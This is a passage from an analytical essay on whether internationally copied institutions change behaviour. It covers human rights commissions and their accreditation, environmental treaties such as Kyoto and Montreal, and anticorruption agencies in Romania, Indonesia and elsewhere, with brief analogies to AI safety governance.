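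Welch prefers the comparison among ratifiers because most states ratified the convention before founding a commission. The most common year for ratifying was 1987, and the most common for founding a commission was 1996. That is a sensible reason to ask his question, but it does not explain the opposite result, which he leaves to later work. In the same model, the independence of a country's courts made more difference to torture than any other factor, including a commission.

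### Which powers make a commission effective

These averages all mix strong commissions with weak ones. Some rest on a constitution or a law, while others rest on an executive order that a president can withdraw. In some countries the government can dismiss commissioners only for misconduct or a similar cause. Some commissions can open public inquiries, compel witnesses to testify and take cases to court.

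In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) studied how the wording of the UN's text affected which of these safeguards governments adopted. They call a provision firm if it is precise and unconditional, and flexible if it is vague, optional or conditional. For example, a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical is firm, while a duty to destroy "substantial quantities" is flexible, because a government that destroys 500 tons can argue that it has complied.

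Researchers usually learn little by comparing firm provisions with flexible ones, because diplomats tend to reserve firm wording for things their governments find easy. The Paris Principles are an exception, because a handful of people who did not represent states decided what to include, in three days and with very little information. Linos and Pegram read the drafts and minutes and interviewed key participants. They found that the safeguards with firm wording had been about as common in earlier commissions, as controversial at the meeting and as highly rated by experts as those with flexible wording.

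Linos and Pegram then checked the commissions in 107 countries for 22 safeguards. In commissions founded after the Paris meeting, the firmly worded safeguards were much more common than the rest. Flexibly worded safeguards were no more common than those the drafters had left out. Linos and Pegram also compared these commissions with older ones, a more tentative test because the countries may differ in other ways. Firmly worded safeguards had become more common in both democracies and authoritarian states, but in authoritarian states the other safeguards had become rarer.

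Their case studies suggest how this happened. Campaigners cited the firm passages to press politicians for a full set of powers, while politicians cited the flexible ones when they wanted to leave out a safeguard that other commissions in their region had. A weak recommendation could therefore do harm by giving a government an international text to cite when it withheld a power.

These results concern only how governments designed their commissions, because a dictator can copy a safeguard into a law and then ignore it. In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, Linos and Pegram (2017) then studied whether the safeguards make commissions more effective. Their statistical analysis used measures of democracy, wealth, trade and armed conflict, along with their earlier data on safeguards, and their case studies used interviews with officials, including a former deputy ombudsman of Peru.

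They found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and countries in transition. The pattern was similar when they used a different cutoff for classifying countries as democracies. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helps a commission build broad support. A commission that has helped thousands of people has supporters to defend it when ministers turn against it. It may need them because a legal mandate does not guarantee a budget. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, for example, lost half its workforce in cuts reported in 2012.

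A selection effect could produce the same pattern. Rulers who want a commission to work are more likely to give it powers, so the powers may merely reflect the rulers' intentions. The 2016 results partly address this objection for the firmly worded safeguards, which authoritarian governments adopted because they were in the UN's text, and probably not because they wanted a strong commission. But the Paris Principles let governments choose whether to include complaint handling, since a national institution "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints". A government's intentions could therefore easily explain the result for this safeguard, which Linos and Pegram single out as particularly useful.

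The results still suggest checking whether an AI safety institute has a basis in law and a right of access to developers' models, which would be the nearest equivalents to a commission's statute and its power to compel evidence. Based on the evidence from Paris, a summit declaration that asks governments to consider such powers "where appropriate" would probably achieve no more than one that left them out.

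### Grades from other commissions

Unlike most non-binding texts, the Paris Principles also have a system of inspection. The commissions run it themselves through their worldwide association, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI). GANHRI gives an A to commissions that comply fully with the Principles and a B to those that comply in part. Commissions with an A have the right to speak in the UN Human Rights Council. In March 2025, Nepal's commission sent officials to Geneva to answer questions from a panel with members from New Zealand, South Africa, Honduras and Serbia. The panel recommended that the commission keep its A, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal human rights body set to retain its ‘A’ global ranking* (2025). GANHRI's Bureau makes the final decision.

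Meyer and Rowan would have expected reviews by fellow members to be ceremonial, and the results partly support this. The *Status accreditation chart NHRIs* (2024) lists 91 commissions with an A and only 27 with a B. Qatar's human rights committee kept its A in 2016 although the campaign group Alkarama complained that it was not independent of the executive. But the reviewers sometimes downgrade commissions, as they did in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela between 2007 and 2015. Burundi's commission had an A in 2012, fell to a B in 2017 and regained its A in 2021, but the reviewers recommended another downgrade in 2024.

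In October 2025, the reviewers recommended downgrading Iraq's commission to a B, according to MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025). In June 2026, 13 international rights groups warned that a bill in Bangladesh could turn the country's commission into a largely "symbolic body" without the authority or independence to hold anyone to account, according to IANS's *13 global rights groups urge Bangladesh to revise NHRC Bill* (2026). A government can evidently weaken a commission long after founding it, so a commission with a good grade one year may not keep it the next.

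India's case shows how slowly the accreditation system works. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026), a statement by human rights groups and individuals, traces the reviewers' formal concerns back to 2011. The reviewers postponed a decision on India's commission in 2016, renewed its A status in 2017, and postponed again in 2023 and 2024. One of their main objections was that the commission relies on police officers lent by the government to investigate abuses, including those by the police.

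In March 2025, the reviewers recommended downgrading India's commission from A to B and gave it a year to improve. The commission challenged the recommendation with support from the commissions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA’s downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025). GANHRI rejected the challenge in December 2025, but moved the next review from March to November 2026. India's commission therefore still had its A rating more than a year after the reviewers recommended the downgrade.

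The commission responded to the threat by opening more cases on its own initiative, improving its public communications and redesigning its website. Front Line Defenders and the other signatories call these changes cosmetic. They say the new site shows totals for complaints and closed cases but omits the figures on deaths in custody that the old one gave. The commission proposed internal rules that would let it use investigators from outside the police, but according to its own website, the investigation division still consists only of police officers. The signatories were campaigning for the downgrade, so they had reason to describe the commission unfavourably, but they acknowledge the increase in cases, and anyone can check their claim about the investigators. On their evidence, the reviewers' pressure changed the commission's public presentation and increased its activity to some extent,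 but did not change who investigates the police.

The reviewers' findings may also have an effect inside India. Ujjal Bhuyan, a judge of India's Supreme Court, drew attention to the recommended downgrade in a speech on 4 December 2026, as Joshi reported in *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (2026). He also said the commission could have opened its own inquiry into the ethnic violence in the state of Manipur, according to Hindustan Times' *SC judge Justice Ujjal Bhuyan questions NHRC’s inaction during Manipur violence* (2026). The commission already had the power to do so without a complaint.

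## Environment ministries and climate agreements

Pollution is easier to measure than torture. Statisticians can work out a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, and air-sampling stations detect ozone-destroying gases whether or not anyone reports releasing them. These measurements contain errors, but they don't rise just because monitors become stricter. Environmental policy is therefore a good test of whether behaviour changes after governments adopt an internationally promoted model. Governments have adopted many such models, including environment ministries, laws that require a study of a project's environmental effects before approval, and nearly 700 international agreements.

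### Where the ministries came from

Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000), in *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, proposed that governments set up environmental institutions because the worldwide idea of a proper state had changed to include care for the environment. On this account, governments did so whether or not they had a serious pollution problem. The usual explanation had been that they were responding to demand from their own citizens, which grew as the country's air and rivers got dirtier and people got richer.

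The three sociologists tested this with event-history analysis, the method Kim later used for human rights commissions. They applied it to national parks, chapters of international environmental associations, memberships in intergovernmental environmental organisations, impact-assessment laws and environment ministries. The global model explained the spread of all five better than pollution and wealth did. It had the most influence in countries with many international ties and domestic scientific bodies able to take up the idea.

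Impact assessment began in the United States in 1969, when Congress passed an environmental law that required federal agencies to study a project's effects before deciding on it. The requirement was added almost as an afterthought. More than 100 other countries later adopted the procedure, as did international lenders, according to *Environmental Impact Assessment*. Because the World Bank requires environmental assessments, a government that wants its loans has a financial reason to adopt the procedure, whatever its officials think of it. The procedure is also easy to accept because the American law requires agencies to describe the damage but not to avoid it.

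At its best, impact assessment has led agencies to change or cancel proposals. Brazil has some of the strongest procedures in Latin America, but Hochstetler's study of the region, *Environmental impact assessment*, found that the people involved there disagreed about how well the procedures worked, partly because they used different standards. For example, a construction company may judge them by how soon it gets a permit, and a village downstream by whether they protect its fish.

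Global models reach every government, so they can't by themselves explain why one country founds an environment ministry decades before its neighbour. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, studied domestic conditions in each country between 1960 and 2009. They found that governments had strong incentives to found a ministry when the country was democratising while environmental problems were prominent internationally. They argue that such domestic change makes a country more responsive to foreign pressure, to outside help with building its administration, and to lessons from abroad. A new democratic government is reorganising the state anyway, and probably wants recognition and aid from the countries that promote the model.

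This finding qualifies the global account more than it contradicts it, since the model still comes from abroad. But it makes a ministry's effect harder to measure. The Czech environment ministry dates from 1990, just after communist rule ended. Czech carbon dioxide emissions fell in the following years, largely because heavy industry shrank. Anyone who compared emissions before and after 1990 would credit the ministry with a fall it mostly did not cause.

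### Buttel's objection

Frank and colleagues counted parks, laws and ministries but did not measure pollution. In the same issue, the environmental sociologist Frederick Buttel objected that such structures may be largely symbolic and that their spread does not show that governments protect the environment any better. A government can put a national park on land that nobody wants to farm, and its environment ministry may have no say over its energy ministry.

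One answer is that even a symbolic law can be useful to people the government did not have in mind. Longhofer and Schofer (2009), in *The Origins of Environmental Association*, studied when citizens in more than 100 countries formed environmental groups. They describe how impact-assessment laws let citizens challenge projects in court, which gives new groups a reason to form. In rich industrial countries, the number of groups depended largely on domestic conditions such as education, donors and democracy. In developing countries, international organisations and institutions had a powerful influence. Neither pollution nor wealth mattered much anywhere. This fits the case of the Indonesian human rights commission, which also gained people who took it seriously. But a country can have many environmental groups and still have dirty air, so answering Buttel's objection still required evidence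 on emissions.

In 2005, Evan Schofer and Ann Hironaka compared emissions of carbon dioxide and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators) with the growth of international environmental treaties and organisations. As this international regime became more elaborate, emissions of both were lower than would otherwise have been expected. Schofer and Hironaka did not expect this effect from every regime, but from those that are highly structured, last a long time and reach people at several levels at once (ministries, companies, scientists and citizens, for example). A summit declaration with no staff or follow-up meets none of these conditions.

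Their result is weaker evidence than it appears, because anything else that grew steadily over the same decades, such as nuclear power or engine efficiency, could produce a similar association. CFC production later almost stopped, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by nearly 75% between 1990 and 2024. The same ministries and many of the same campaigners worked on both problems, so the general strength of the environmental regime cannot explain the difference.

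### Can many weak influences add up?

Case studies of environmental treaties tend to find them weak, while statistical studies tend to find that conditions improve. Hironaka suggested that both could be right because many weak influences, like a swarm of bees, can together have a large effect. For example, suppose ten influences, including a treaty, a ministry and a consumer campaign, each cut a country's emissions by 1%. Together they cut emissions by almost 10%, but researchers who study them one at a time and can only detect effects larger than 3% will not detect any of them.

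Sulphur pollution may be an example of what Hironaka calls "institutional drift", in which pressures from many directions gradually align and practice changes without a close link to any formal policy, sometimes even before the policy exists. Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta found in 2011 that two European treaties on sulphur dioxide had no effect on emissions, although emissions had fallen steeply across Europe. A sceptic would reply that power stations switched from coal to natural gas because gas was cheap, and the fall in emissions is consistent with both explanations.

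One way to test Hironaka's swarm argument is to compare two countries with similar industries and energy costs, where one has joined far more treaties and has far more campaigners and environmental officials. If the argument is right, pollution should fall faster in that country, a difference that prices and technology would not predict. If it doesn't, that would count against the argument. Rising global emissions alone do not refute it, because Hironaka claims only that international efforts have slowed the damage in many cases.

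Evidence from farming gives the argument some support. Shorette (2012), in *Outcomes of Global Environmentalism*, compared the use of chemical fertilisers and pesticides across countries and found that those more integrated into world culture used less. However, the size of the effect depended on a country's position in the world economy, which in this theory ranges from a rich core to a poor periphery. Shared ideas about the environment evidently do not work equally well everywhere.

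The United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in January 2026 is another test of Hironaka's claim that no single influence is decisive. If the claim is right, the withdrawal alone should make little difference to American emissions. A clear rise that researchers could trace to the withdrawal would count against it. Isolating that effect will be hard because the same government also abandoned climate policies at home.

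Consumers are also a problem for Hironaka's swarm explanation, which counts "green" citizens and consumers among the bees. If environmental values had spread through rich societies, people there should have changed what they buy as well as what their factories emit. Researchers can check this using the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty signed in 1997.

### Kyoto moved some emissions abroad

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gases that industrialised countries emitted within their own borders. China and India had no limits, and the United States never ratified it. Young (2011) distinguishes between the rules and bodies an environmental regime creates, the changes in behaviour that follow, and progress on the problem that led governments to create it. A treaty can achieve the first two without the third, which is an example of means-ends decoupling.

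Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr looked for this in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011). A country's carbon footprint counts the emissions caused by what its residents consume and invest in, wherever the goods were made. If a Chinese factory makes a steel beam for a German building, the emissions count as China's domestic emissions but as part of Germany's footprint. The footprint is F = E + N, where E is domestic emissions and N is the carbon embodied in imports minus that in exports. Kyoto limited E, but the climate depends on total emissions, so a country that lowers E and raises N by the same amount has not helped the climate.

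Aichele and Felbermayr calculated footprints for 40 countries that produced over 80% of the world's carbon dioxide. They compared each country's average for 1997–2000 with its average for 2004–2007, leaving out the years in which most governments ratified. Emissions per person grew by 4% in countries with Kyoto commitments and by 20% in the others.

Much of that gap could be a selection effect, since a government that expects its emissions to fall anyway loses little by promising to cut them. The two economists addressed this with an instrument, meaning something that influences whether a country commits but has no other connection with its emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. Governments that accept one demanding international treaty tend to accept others, and members of the court were about 44 percentage points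 more likely to have Kyoto commitments. Joining the court does not itself reduce emissions, so if countries that committed to Kyoto because they tend to accept such treaties cut their emissions, Kyoto probably caused the cut.

Aichele and Felbermayr predicted which countries would commit, then related changes in emissions to the predicted commitments instead of the actual ones. They based the predictions on whether a country belonged to the court, whether large countries nearby did, and how fast the country's population had grown earlier. They included population growth because countries with fast-growing populations were less likely to commit.

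They estimated that a commitment lowered domestic emissions by about 7%, did not lower the carbon footprint, and raised the ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. These estimates are not quite consistent if "did not lower" means "left unchanged". An example is a country that would have emitted 100 million tonnes without Kyoto and whose imports and exports contained equal amounts of carbon.

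| Million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Without Kyoto | With Kyoto, footprint unchanged | With Kyoto, footprint up 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic emissions | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| Net carbon imports | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Footprint | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| Net imports as a share of domestic emissions | 0% | 7.5% | 14% |

If the footprint is unchanged (middle column), net imports rise to only 7.5% of domestic emissions, and the treaty moves 7 million tonnes of emissions abroad without changing the world's total. If the footprint rises by 6% (last column), net imports reach 14% and world emissions rise, perhaps because the factories that took over the work burned more coal. The 6% rise was the central estimate, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

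Aichele and Felbermayr describe the Kyoto Protocol as having affected firms but not consumers. Factories responded to a legal limit, but people who supposedly shared the new environmental values kept buying goods that took as much carbon to produce as before. This counts against the swarm explanation, at least for these countries and years.

Membership of the court predicted Kyoto commitments only weakly when the study used it without population growth as a second predictor. It scored 4.33 on a statistic that should be at least 10 by the usual rule of thumb. The result therefore depends mostly on past population growth, which could affect emissions in other ways, for instance through the number of new homes a country has to build. Other events in Europe during those years could also distort the result, because most European countries joined the court and took on binding Kyoto limits, while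 the United States, China and India did neither. For example, the euro rose strongly against the dollar after 2002, which made imports cheaper for many of the countries with commitments.

The 7% estimate also depends on which countries are in the sample. When Aichele and Felbermayr left out the eight formerly communist countries, they found no measurable fall in domestic emissions, and footprints rose by about 12%. In that version, Kyoto looks more like a promise that governments had not yet carried out than like means-ends decoupling. They still had time, because the limits applied to 2008–2012 and the data stop in 2007. Footprints did not fall in any version, with or without China.

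Aichele and Felbermayr conclude that a climate treaty must either cover all the major economies or let its members tax the carbon in imports. In January 2026 the European Union began charging for the carbon in imported steel, cement and a few other goods. A national rule on testing AI models could fail as Kyoto did if developers trained or released their models in another country.

### Why the ozone treaty worked better

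In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a history by an environmental policy institute, traces the first effects to this warning and the accompanying call for a consumer boycott. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty at first, and they promised only to halve their CFC use over about 12 years. They later tightened the schedule several times. Every country has now joined, and together they have almost eliminated nearly 100 ozone-destroying chemicals.

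This was manageable because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies were also the most likely to invent the replacements and profit from them. Falkner (2005) argues that the pace of the phase-out depended on how the industries that used CFCs planned to convert, and on the technical solutions that the producers could offer them. New scientific findings mattered too, but refrigerator manufacturers could not stop using CFCs until they had a substitute.

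The Montreal Protocol also discouraged companies from moving production to non-member countries, a problem that weakened Kyoto. Members had to ban CFC imports from those countries, so a company gained little by moving its factory there and shipping the gas back. Countries that stayed out lost access to the main markets. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer members helped developing countries convert their factories, which removed much of the reason to stay out.

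How much the treaty contributed to this success is less certain. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that signatories had reduced their CFC emissions well before the Protocol came into force in 1989. Companies may have acted early because they knew the rules were coming. But governments may also have signed because they had already decided to cut emissions, as some legal scholars suspect happens with human rights treaties. This second explanation best fits the modest first promises of the late 1980s. It is much harder to believe that every developing country would have given up a cheap and useful chemical without the trade ban and the fund.

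Independent measurement later helped to keep members in compliance. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no new production. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Outsiders have no equivalent measurement to show whether a company has skipped a safety test on an AI model. Like the CFC industry, the AI industry has few leading producers, but its leading producers have no safer substitute they could sell at a similar profit.

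Even within the ozone treaty, progress depended heavily on substitutes. Methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests, also destroys ozone, and rich countries agreed to give it up by 2005. The treaty's members, trade rules and fund were the same as for CFCs. But California strawberry growers said they had no replacement that worked as well at a similar cost, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for about another decade.

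## Anticorruption agencies

An anticorruption agency is a permanent state body that specialises in preventing, investigating or prosecuting corruption. Like a human rights commission, it monitors the government that funds it, but some agencies can also send ministers to prison, so politicians have more reason to keep them weak. Both parties to a bribe usually want to keep it secret, so nobody can measure an agency's results directly, the way scientists measured CFCs in the air.

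### How two agencies became a model

Singapore set up its Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau in 1952. Hong Kong followed in 1974 with the Independent Commission Against Corruption, after a senior police officer under investigation fled to Britain. The Hong Kong commission had one department to investigate, one to advise public offices on how to make bribery harder, and one to educate the public. A committee of private citizens reviewed closed cases to check that investigators had good reasons for dropping them. Both cities became much less corrupt and much richer, and the agencies got a good deal of the credit.

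*Anti-corruption agencies* (De Sousa, 2009) traces how international organisations turned this local success into a standard after the Cold War. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, recommended specialised bodies in 1996. Regional agreements in Europe, the Americas and Africa followed, then the United Nations Convention against Corruption in 2003. Countries also founded agencies as part of preparing to join the European Union, including Lithuania in 1997, Croatia in 2001, and Latvia and Romania in 2002. A small industry of trainers and advisers grew up around the new bodies. Heaven and Zaum, in *Drivers of Institutional Diffusion*, count more than 80 countries that followed Hong Kong and Singapore, and broader definitions give more than 150.

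The convention asks each state for "a body or bodies or persons" specialised in fighting corruption through law enforcement, so a government could comply by training a few prosecutors rather than creating a new agency. Heaven and Zaum ask why so many governments chose a separate agency when they could have strengthened the police and courts, which would have been politically easier. Chrun (2019), in *Anticorruption Agencies in Democracies*, suggests that voters who distrust the police and courts are more impressed by something new.

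Chrun followed 91 democracies from 1987 to 2016, during which 60 founded their first anticorruption agency. Governments were more likely to found one when experts perceived more corruption and when the press was freer, though the evidence on press freedom was weaker. Ties to international organisations, EU membership and loans from the International Monetary Fund made no detectable difference. This does not rule out an effect of international promotion. As with environment ministries, foreign organisations may have supplied the idea, while domestic events, in this case scandals, prompted governments to act on it.

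International ties did seem to affect which powers the agencies received. Chrun scored each of the 60 agencies 0 if it could neither investigate nor prosecute, 1 if it could only investigate, and 2 if it could do both. An agency scored about 0.45 points higher if its country had twice as many INGO memberships as an otherwise similar country. Chrun acknowledges that selection may have affected this result, because the comparison leaves out countries without an agency.

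### What the copies lacked

Hong Kong's commission reported directly to the governor and had wide investigative powers. About a third of the agencies in Chrun's sample could neither investigate nor prosecute. France's first agency, founded in 1993, could collect information about people, but nobody had to provide it.

Many of the copied agencies also lacked suitable staff. De Sousa found that most recruited officers from existing law enforcement bodies, some of which had serious corruption problems. These recruits often received no special training or proper security check. Governments spent much more time on an agency's legal form than on what it was supposed to do.

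Even a well-staffed agency needs working courts. Investigators can build a strong case against a minister and then see a judge delay it until the legal time limit runs out. Singapore and Hong Kong had working courts and governments that generally let investigators do their work. Donors could copy the structure of those agencies in other countries, but they could not supply these conditions.

### No effect on average

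*The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development* (Jenkins, Maslen and Bak, 2021) is an evidence review written for Transparency International, an INGO that campaigns against corruption. It reports that in 2011 Alina Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues compared countries and found no significant association between having an agency and a lower risk of corruption. In 2017, Mungiu-Pippidi and Ramin Dadašov looked at 99 countries for the ten years before and after each introduced an agency, and found that average corruption risk did not improve significantly.

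These results are strong evidence that founding an agency does not usually bring a large improvement, but they are much weaker evidence that no agency works, for three reasons.

Chrun found that governments tend to create agencies where people perceive a lot of corruption. Countries with agencies could therefore look worse than others even if every agency helped a little. The before-and-after study largely avoids this problem. If anything, it should have favoured the agencies, since a country that creates one during a scandal may improve afterwards anyway.

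Another problem is how the 2017 study measured corruption. It used the International Country Risk Guide, a set of ratings for investors, in which the median country's corruption score did not improve between 1985 and 2009. Corruption may not have changed, but a rating that seldom moves is also poor at detecting modest success. And when an agency puts a minister on trial, newspapers report more on corruption, which could make raters think it is getting worse.

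An average can also hide a few successes. Suppose 100 countries set up agencies, and ten of the agencies each improve their country's corruption score by one point on a six-point scale, while the other 90 do nothing. The average improvement is 0.1 points. If scores also drift up or down by about one point for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the average is 1/√100, or 0.1. A researcher would need an average of about 0.2 to call the result significant, so they would report no effect even though ten countries had become much less corrupt.

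Two studies cited by Jenkins and colleagues suggest what might distinguish the successful agencies. In a 2010 study of 78 countries, Anne van Aaken and colleagues found that perceived corruption was lower where prosecutors were independent of the government in practice. James Alt and David Dreyer Lassen studied American court data from 1977 to 2003 and found that better-funded prosecutors won more convictions, which seemed to deter other officials from corruption. The causation in the first result could run the other way, because an honest government has less to fear from independent prosecutors. But both studies looked at prosecutors' actual independence or resources, which cannot be inferred from an agency's existence. Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues saw no point in an agency where the judiciary is not independent.

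### Why donors and governments settle for appearances

In the Solomon Islands, an international mission to restore justice after a period of violence spent millions of dollars building a modern courthouse and jail. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, and there was a backlog of 800 cases because magistrates seldom came. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses this case to illustrate isomorphic mimicry, the copying of form without function.

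They argue that an organisation can justify its existence either by doing its job well or by resembling a successful organisation elsewhere. Its leaders will choose whichever the people above them reward. If resemblance is rewarded, managers protect the rules and staff do the minimum the rules require. A clerk who finds a better way to trace stolen money gains nothing by it, and may get into trouble for not following the approved procedure.

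Donors reward formal reforms because they can count them. At the end of the year, an aid official can report that a country has passed a law, opened an agency and trained 200 investigators. It may take a decade to find out whether officials take fewer bribes, and then nobody can say which project was responsible. An aid official whose "best practice" project fails is also safer than one who backed an unusual local scheme that failed. A donor could meet its targets in the same way by reporting new AI committees in low-income countries.

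Governments create anticorruption agencies that exist mainly on paper because doing so brings in money and approval without threatening the people who live off bribes. They may do this without cynicism. In *How (Not) to Fix Problems that Matter*, Bridges and Woolcock (2017) reviewed past reforms in Malawi and interviewed people who worked on development there. Reforms commonly produced institutions that looked like those of better-run countries but rarely worked like them, sometimes while officials described steady progress. Governments and donors both had incentives and habits that kept them from looking closely at why the reforms fell short.

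This arrangement prevents learning because nobody questions the copied structure. Since the agency's structure works in Denmark, people blame its failure elsewhere on the staff, the policy or the budget. The donor pays for more training, a better policy or more equipment, or it runs its own project outside the ministry, which succeeds but is too expensive to extend to the whole country. These responses are reasonable, but they delay asking whether this kind of agency suits the country. In Mozambique, the laws and forms for managing public money earned an average grade of B on an international assessment, but their implementation earned a C. Officials there said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

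Pritchett and colleagues call the other half of the problem premature load bearing, which means demanding too much of a new organisation too soon. Their *Capability Traps* (2010) argues that unrealistic expectations strain weak systems so much that they weaken further or collapse. In its first year, an anticorruption agency may have a dozen inexperienced investigators, while the public expects it to jail a former president. If it tries and fails, it may never regain its credibility.

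### Mimicry or an early stage of building?

Pritchett and colleagues illustrated how little progress some states have made by estimating how long each would need to become as capable as Singapore. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. Even if it started at 1, it had gained only 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that pace would need another 300 years to reach 10. Across three such measures, the 15 weakest countries would need an average of 672 years.

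These figures show slow progress but do not show that mimicry caused it, since war and poverty would produce the same numbers. They also extrapolate from each country's past average pace, although a few countries, such as South Korea, have improved very quickly after a poor start.

The mimicry theory is hard to refute if one applies it only after the outcome is known, because one can then call an agency mimicry if it failed and genuine if it succeeded. Many agencies that later did well also began with a statute and an office but no convictions. Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) did not announce its first case for nearly a year. Latvia's agency, the KNAB, reached its full staff of about 130 in about a year and soon exposed high-level corruption, but then discovered that two employees had stolen seized assets worth about $300,000. After ten months, Indonesia's agency would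 have looked more like a façade than Latvia's, but its leaders had spent that time recruiting several hundred people in open competition, training them and writing internal rules.

A lack of early results does not show whether an anticorruption agency is still building capacity or is only mimicry. If it is building capacity, that capacity should visibly grow from year to year as it fills posts, trains investigators and takes on harder cases. If it is mimicry, its form should keep improving while its work stays the same, and donors should keep paying regardless. The difference should be clearest when the agency first pursues someone the government wants to protect. A government that wanted a working agency may complain but will let the case proceed, while one that wanted only the form will obstruct it.

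Donors could also test the theory by changing the incentives. Pritchett and colleagues favour experiments with "Cash on Delivery" aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses the method, and the donor pays once an independent party has confirmed the result. If governments create institutions that exist only on paper mainly because donors pay for them, performance should improve under such contracts. Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry*, a commentary sympathetic to much of the argument, predicts that it would not. In the worst-governed countries, even leaders with an incentive to improve might be unable to do so any faster, and the neediest countries would get the least aid.

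### Romania's two agencies

Romania is close to an experiment because its anticorruption agency went from weak to strong within about a year. Prime Minister Adrian Năstase created the agency, the National Anticorruption Prosecutors' Office (NAPO), by emergency decree in 2002, while Romania was negotiating to join the EU. On paper, it was among the most powerful anticorruption agencies in the world. It could both investigate and prosecute, and the decree provided for 75 prosecutors, 150 police officers and about 95 other staff.

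The justice minister, however, controlled the office's budget and appointed and dismissed its prosecutors. Many of the prosecutors had political patrons, according to a Freedom House report that Chrun cites. In its first reporting period, the office registered 2,285 cases and sent 119 to court, or about 5%, all for petty corruption. The number of cases rose every year, so a donor who counted only staff and cases would have thought the office was improving, but it did not indict any minister or former minister from 2002 to 2005.

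A new government took office at the end of 2004, partly on a promise to fight corruption. The EU was threatening sanctions if it did not. The justice minister, Monica Macovei, an independent jurist, oversaw a reorganisation of the office, which became the National Anticorruption Directorate (DNA) in 2005. Its new chief prosecutor, Daniel Morar, had removed 30 underperforming prosecutors and police officers by the end of that year. The DNA soon indicted two former ministers and one serving minister.

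Chrun concludes that formal powers are necessary but not sufficient, since both agencies had the power to investigate and prosecute. This is correct but incomplete, because the law also changed in ways that mattered. The DNA received a larger budget that no longer depended on the justice ministry, and it regained the right to investigate members of parliament, which a court ruling had taken from the NAPO in 2005. We therefore cannot tell from the Romanian case how much of the improvement came from new people and how much from new rules.

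None of the first three indictments led to a conviction. Judges repeatedly suspended trials to refer questions to the Constitutional Court, which could take a year. The defendants they did convict received an average sentence of only one or two years. In 2010, parliament ended the automatic suspension of trials during such referrals. In 2011, the high court issued sentencing guidelines and gave priority to cases that were about to expire. The agency, which had grown out of a decree by Năstase, prosecuted him for using public funds in his 2004 election campaign, and he went to prison in 2012. Convictions of ministers and former ministers rose from 2013.

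Chrun credits the EU with most of this. The timing supports her, because the fastest reforms came just before Romania joined in 2007, when the EU could still delay its entry. But the EU had made similar criticisms since 2002, and Năstase's government had answered them with minor changes. The 2004 election came so close to the accession deadline that one cannot separate their effects. Convictions rose well after accession, when the EU could still monitor Romania but no longer keep it out, so the agency and the courts had probably gained some strength of their own.

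In terms of the four questions, Romania founded its agency in 2002, equipped it properly in 2005 and 2006, and used it fully only once the courts cooperated. The number of convictions cannot show whether Romanian officials then took fewer bribes, just as the number of recorded torture cases cannot show how much torture took place.

### Retaliation against agencies that work

Even the model agency met resistance. In 1977, Hong Kong police officers stormed the commission's offices, and the governor granted a partial amnesty for older offences. *From Underdogs to Watchdogs* (Kuris, 2014) compared agencies in eight emerging democracies and found that all had faced pushback. It describes a "spoiler trap", in which an agency that pursues powerful people risks losing its powers or being abolished, while one that avoids them looks timid and loses the public support it needs.

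Lithuania's agency investigated ministers and legislators before the 2004 elections. Parliament removed the agency's director, Valentinas Junokas, and its big cases stalled in court. According to Junokas, legislators dropped their threats to close the agency because a multimillion-dollar US programme was funding it. The next director turned to prevention and education, which Kuris regards as a sensible way to prepare for later reform. That may be right, but the case also shows that foreign support can keep an agency open without protecting its investigations of politicians.

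Indonesia's anticorruption agency, the KPK, chose to confront leading officials and at first succeeded. In its early years, it won convictions in every case it brought against them. In 2009, police arrested two of its commissioners on extortion charges. The agency's ethics code required commissioners to log their social meetings, and the logs helped show that the charges were false. A Facebook page supporting the commissioners attracted 1.2 million people, crowds protested, and foreign diplomats lobbied the government. The police admitted fabricating evidence, and parliament dropped an attempt to reduce the agency's powers.

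Parliament tried again in 2019 and succeeded. Despite large student protests, it passed a law that placed the KPK under a supervisory board and made its employees civil servants. In 2021, the agency dismissed investigators who had failed an examination. Jenkins and colleagues describe the examination as little more than a loyalty test and suggest that the KPK may have become too effective.

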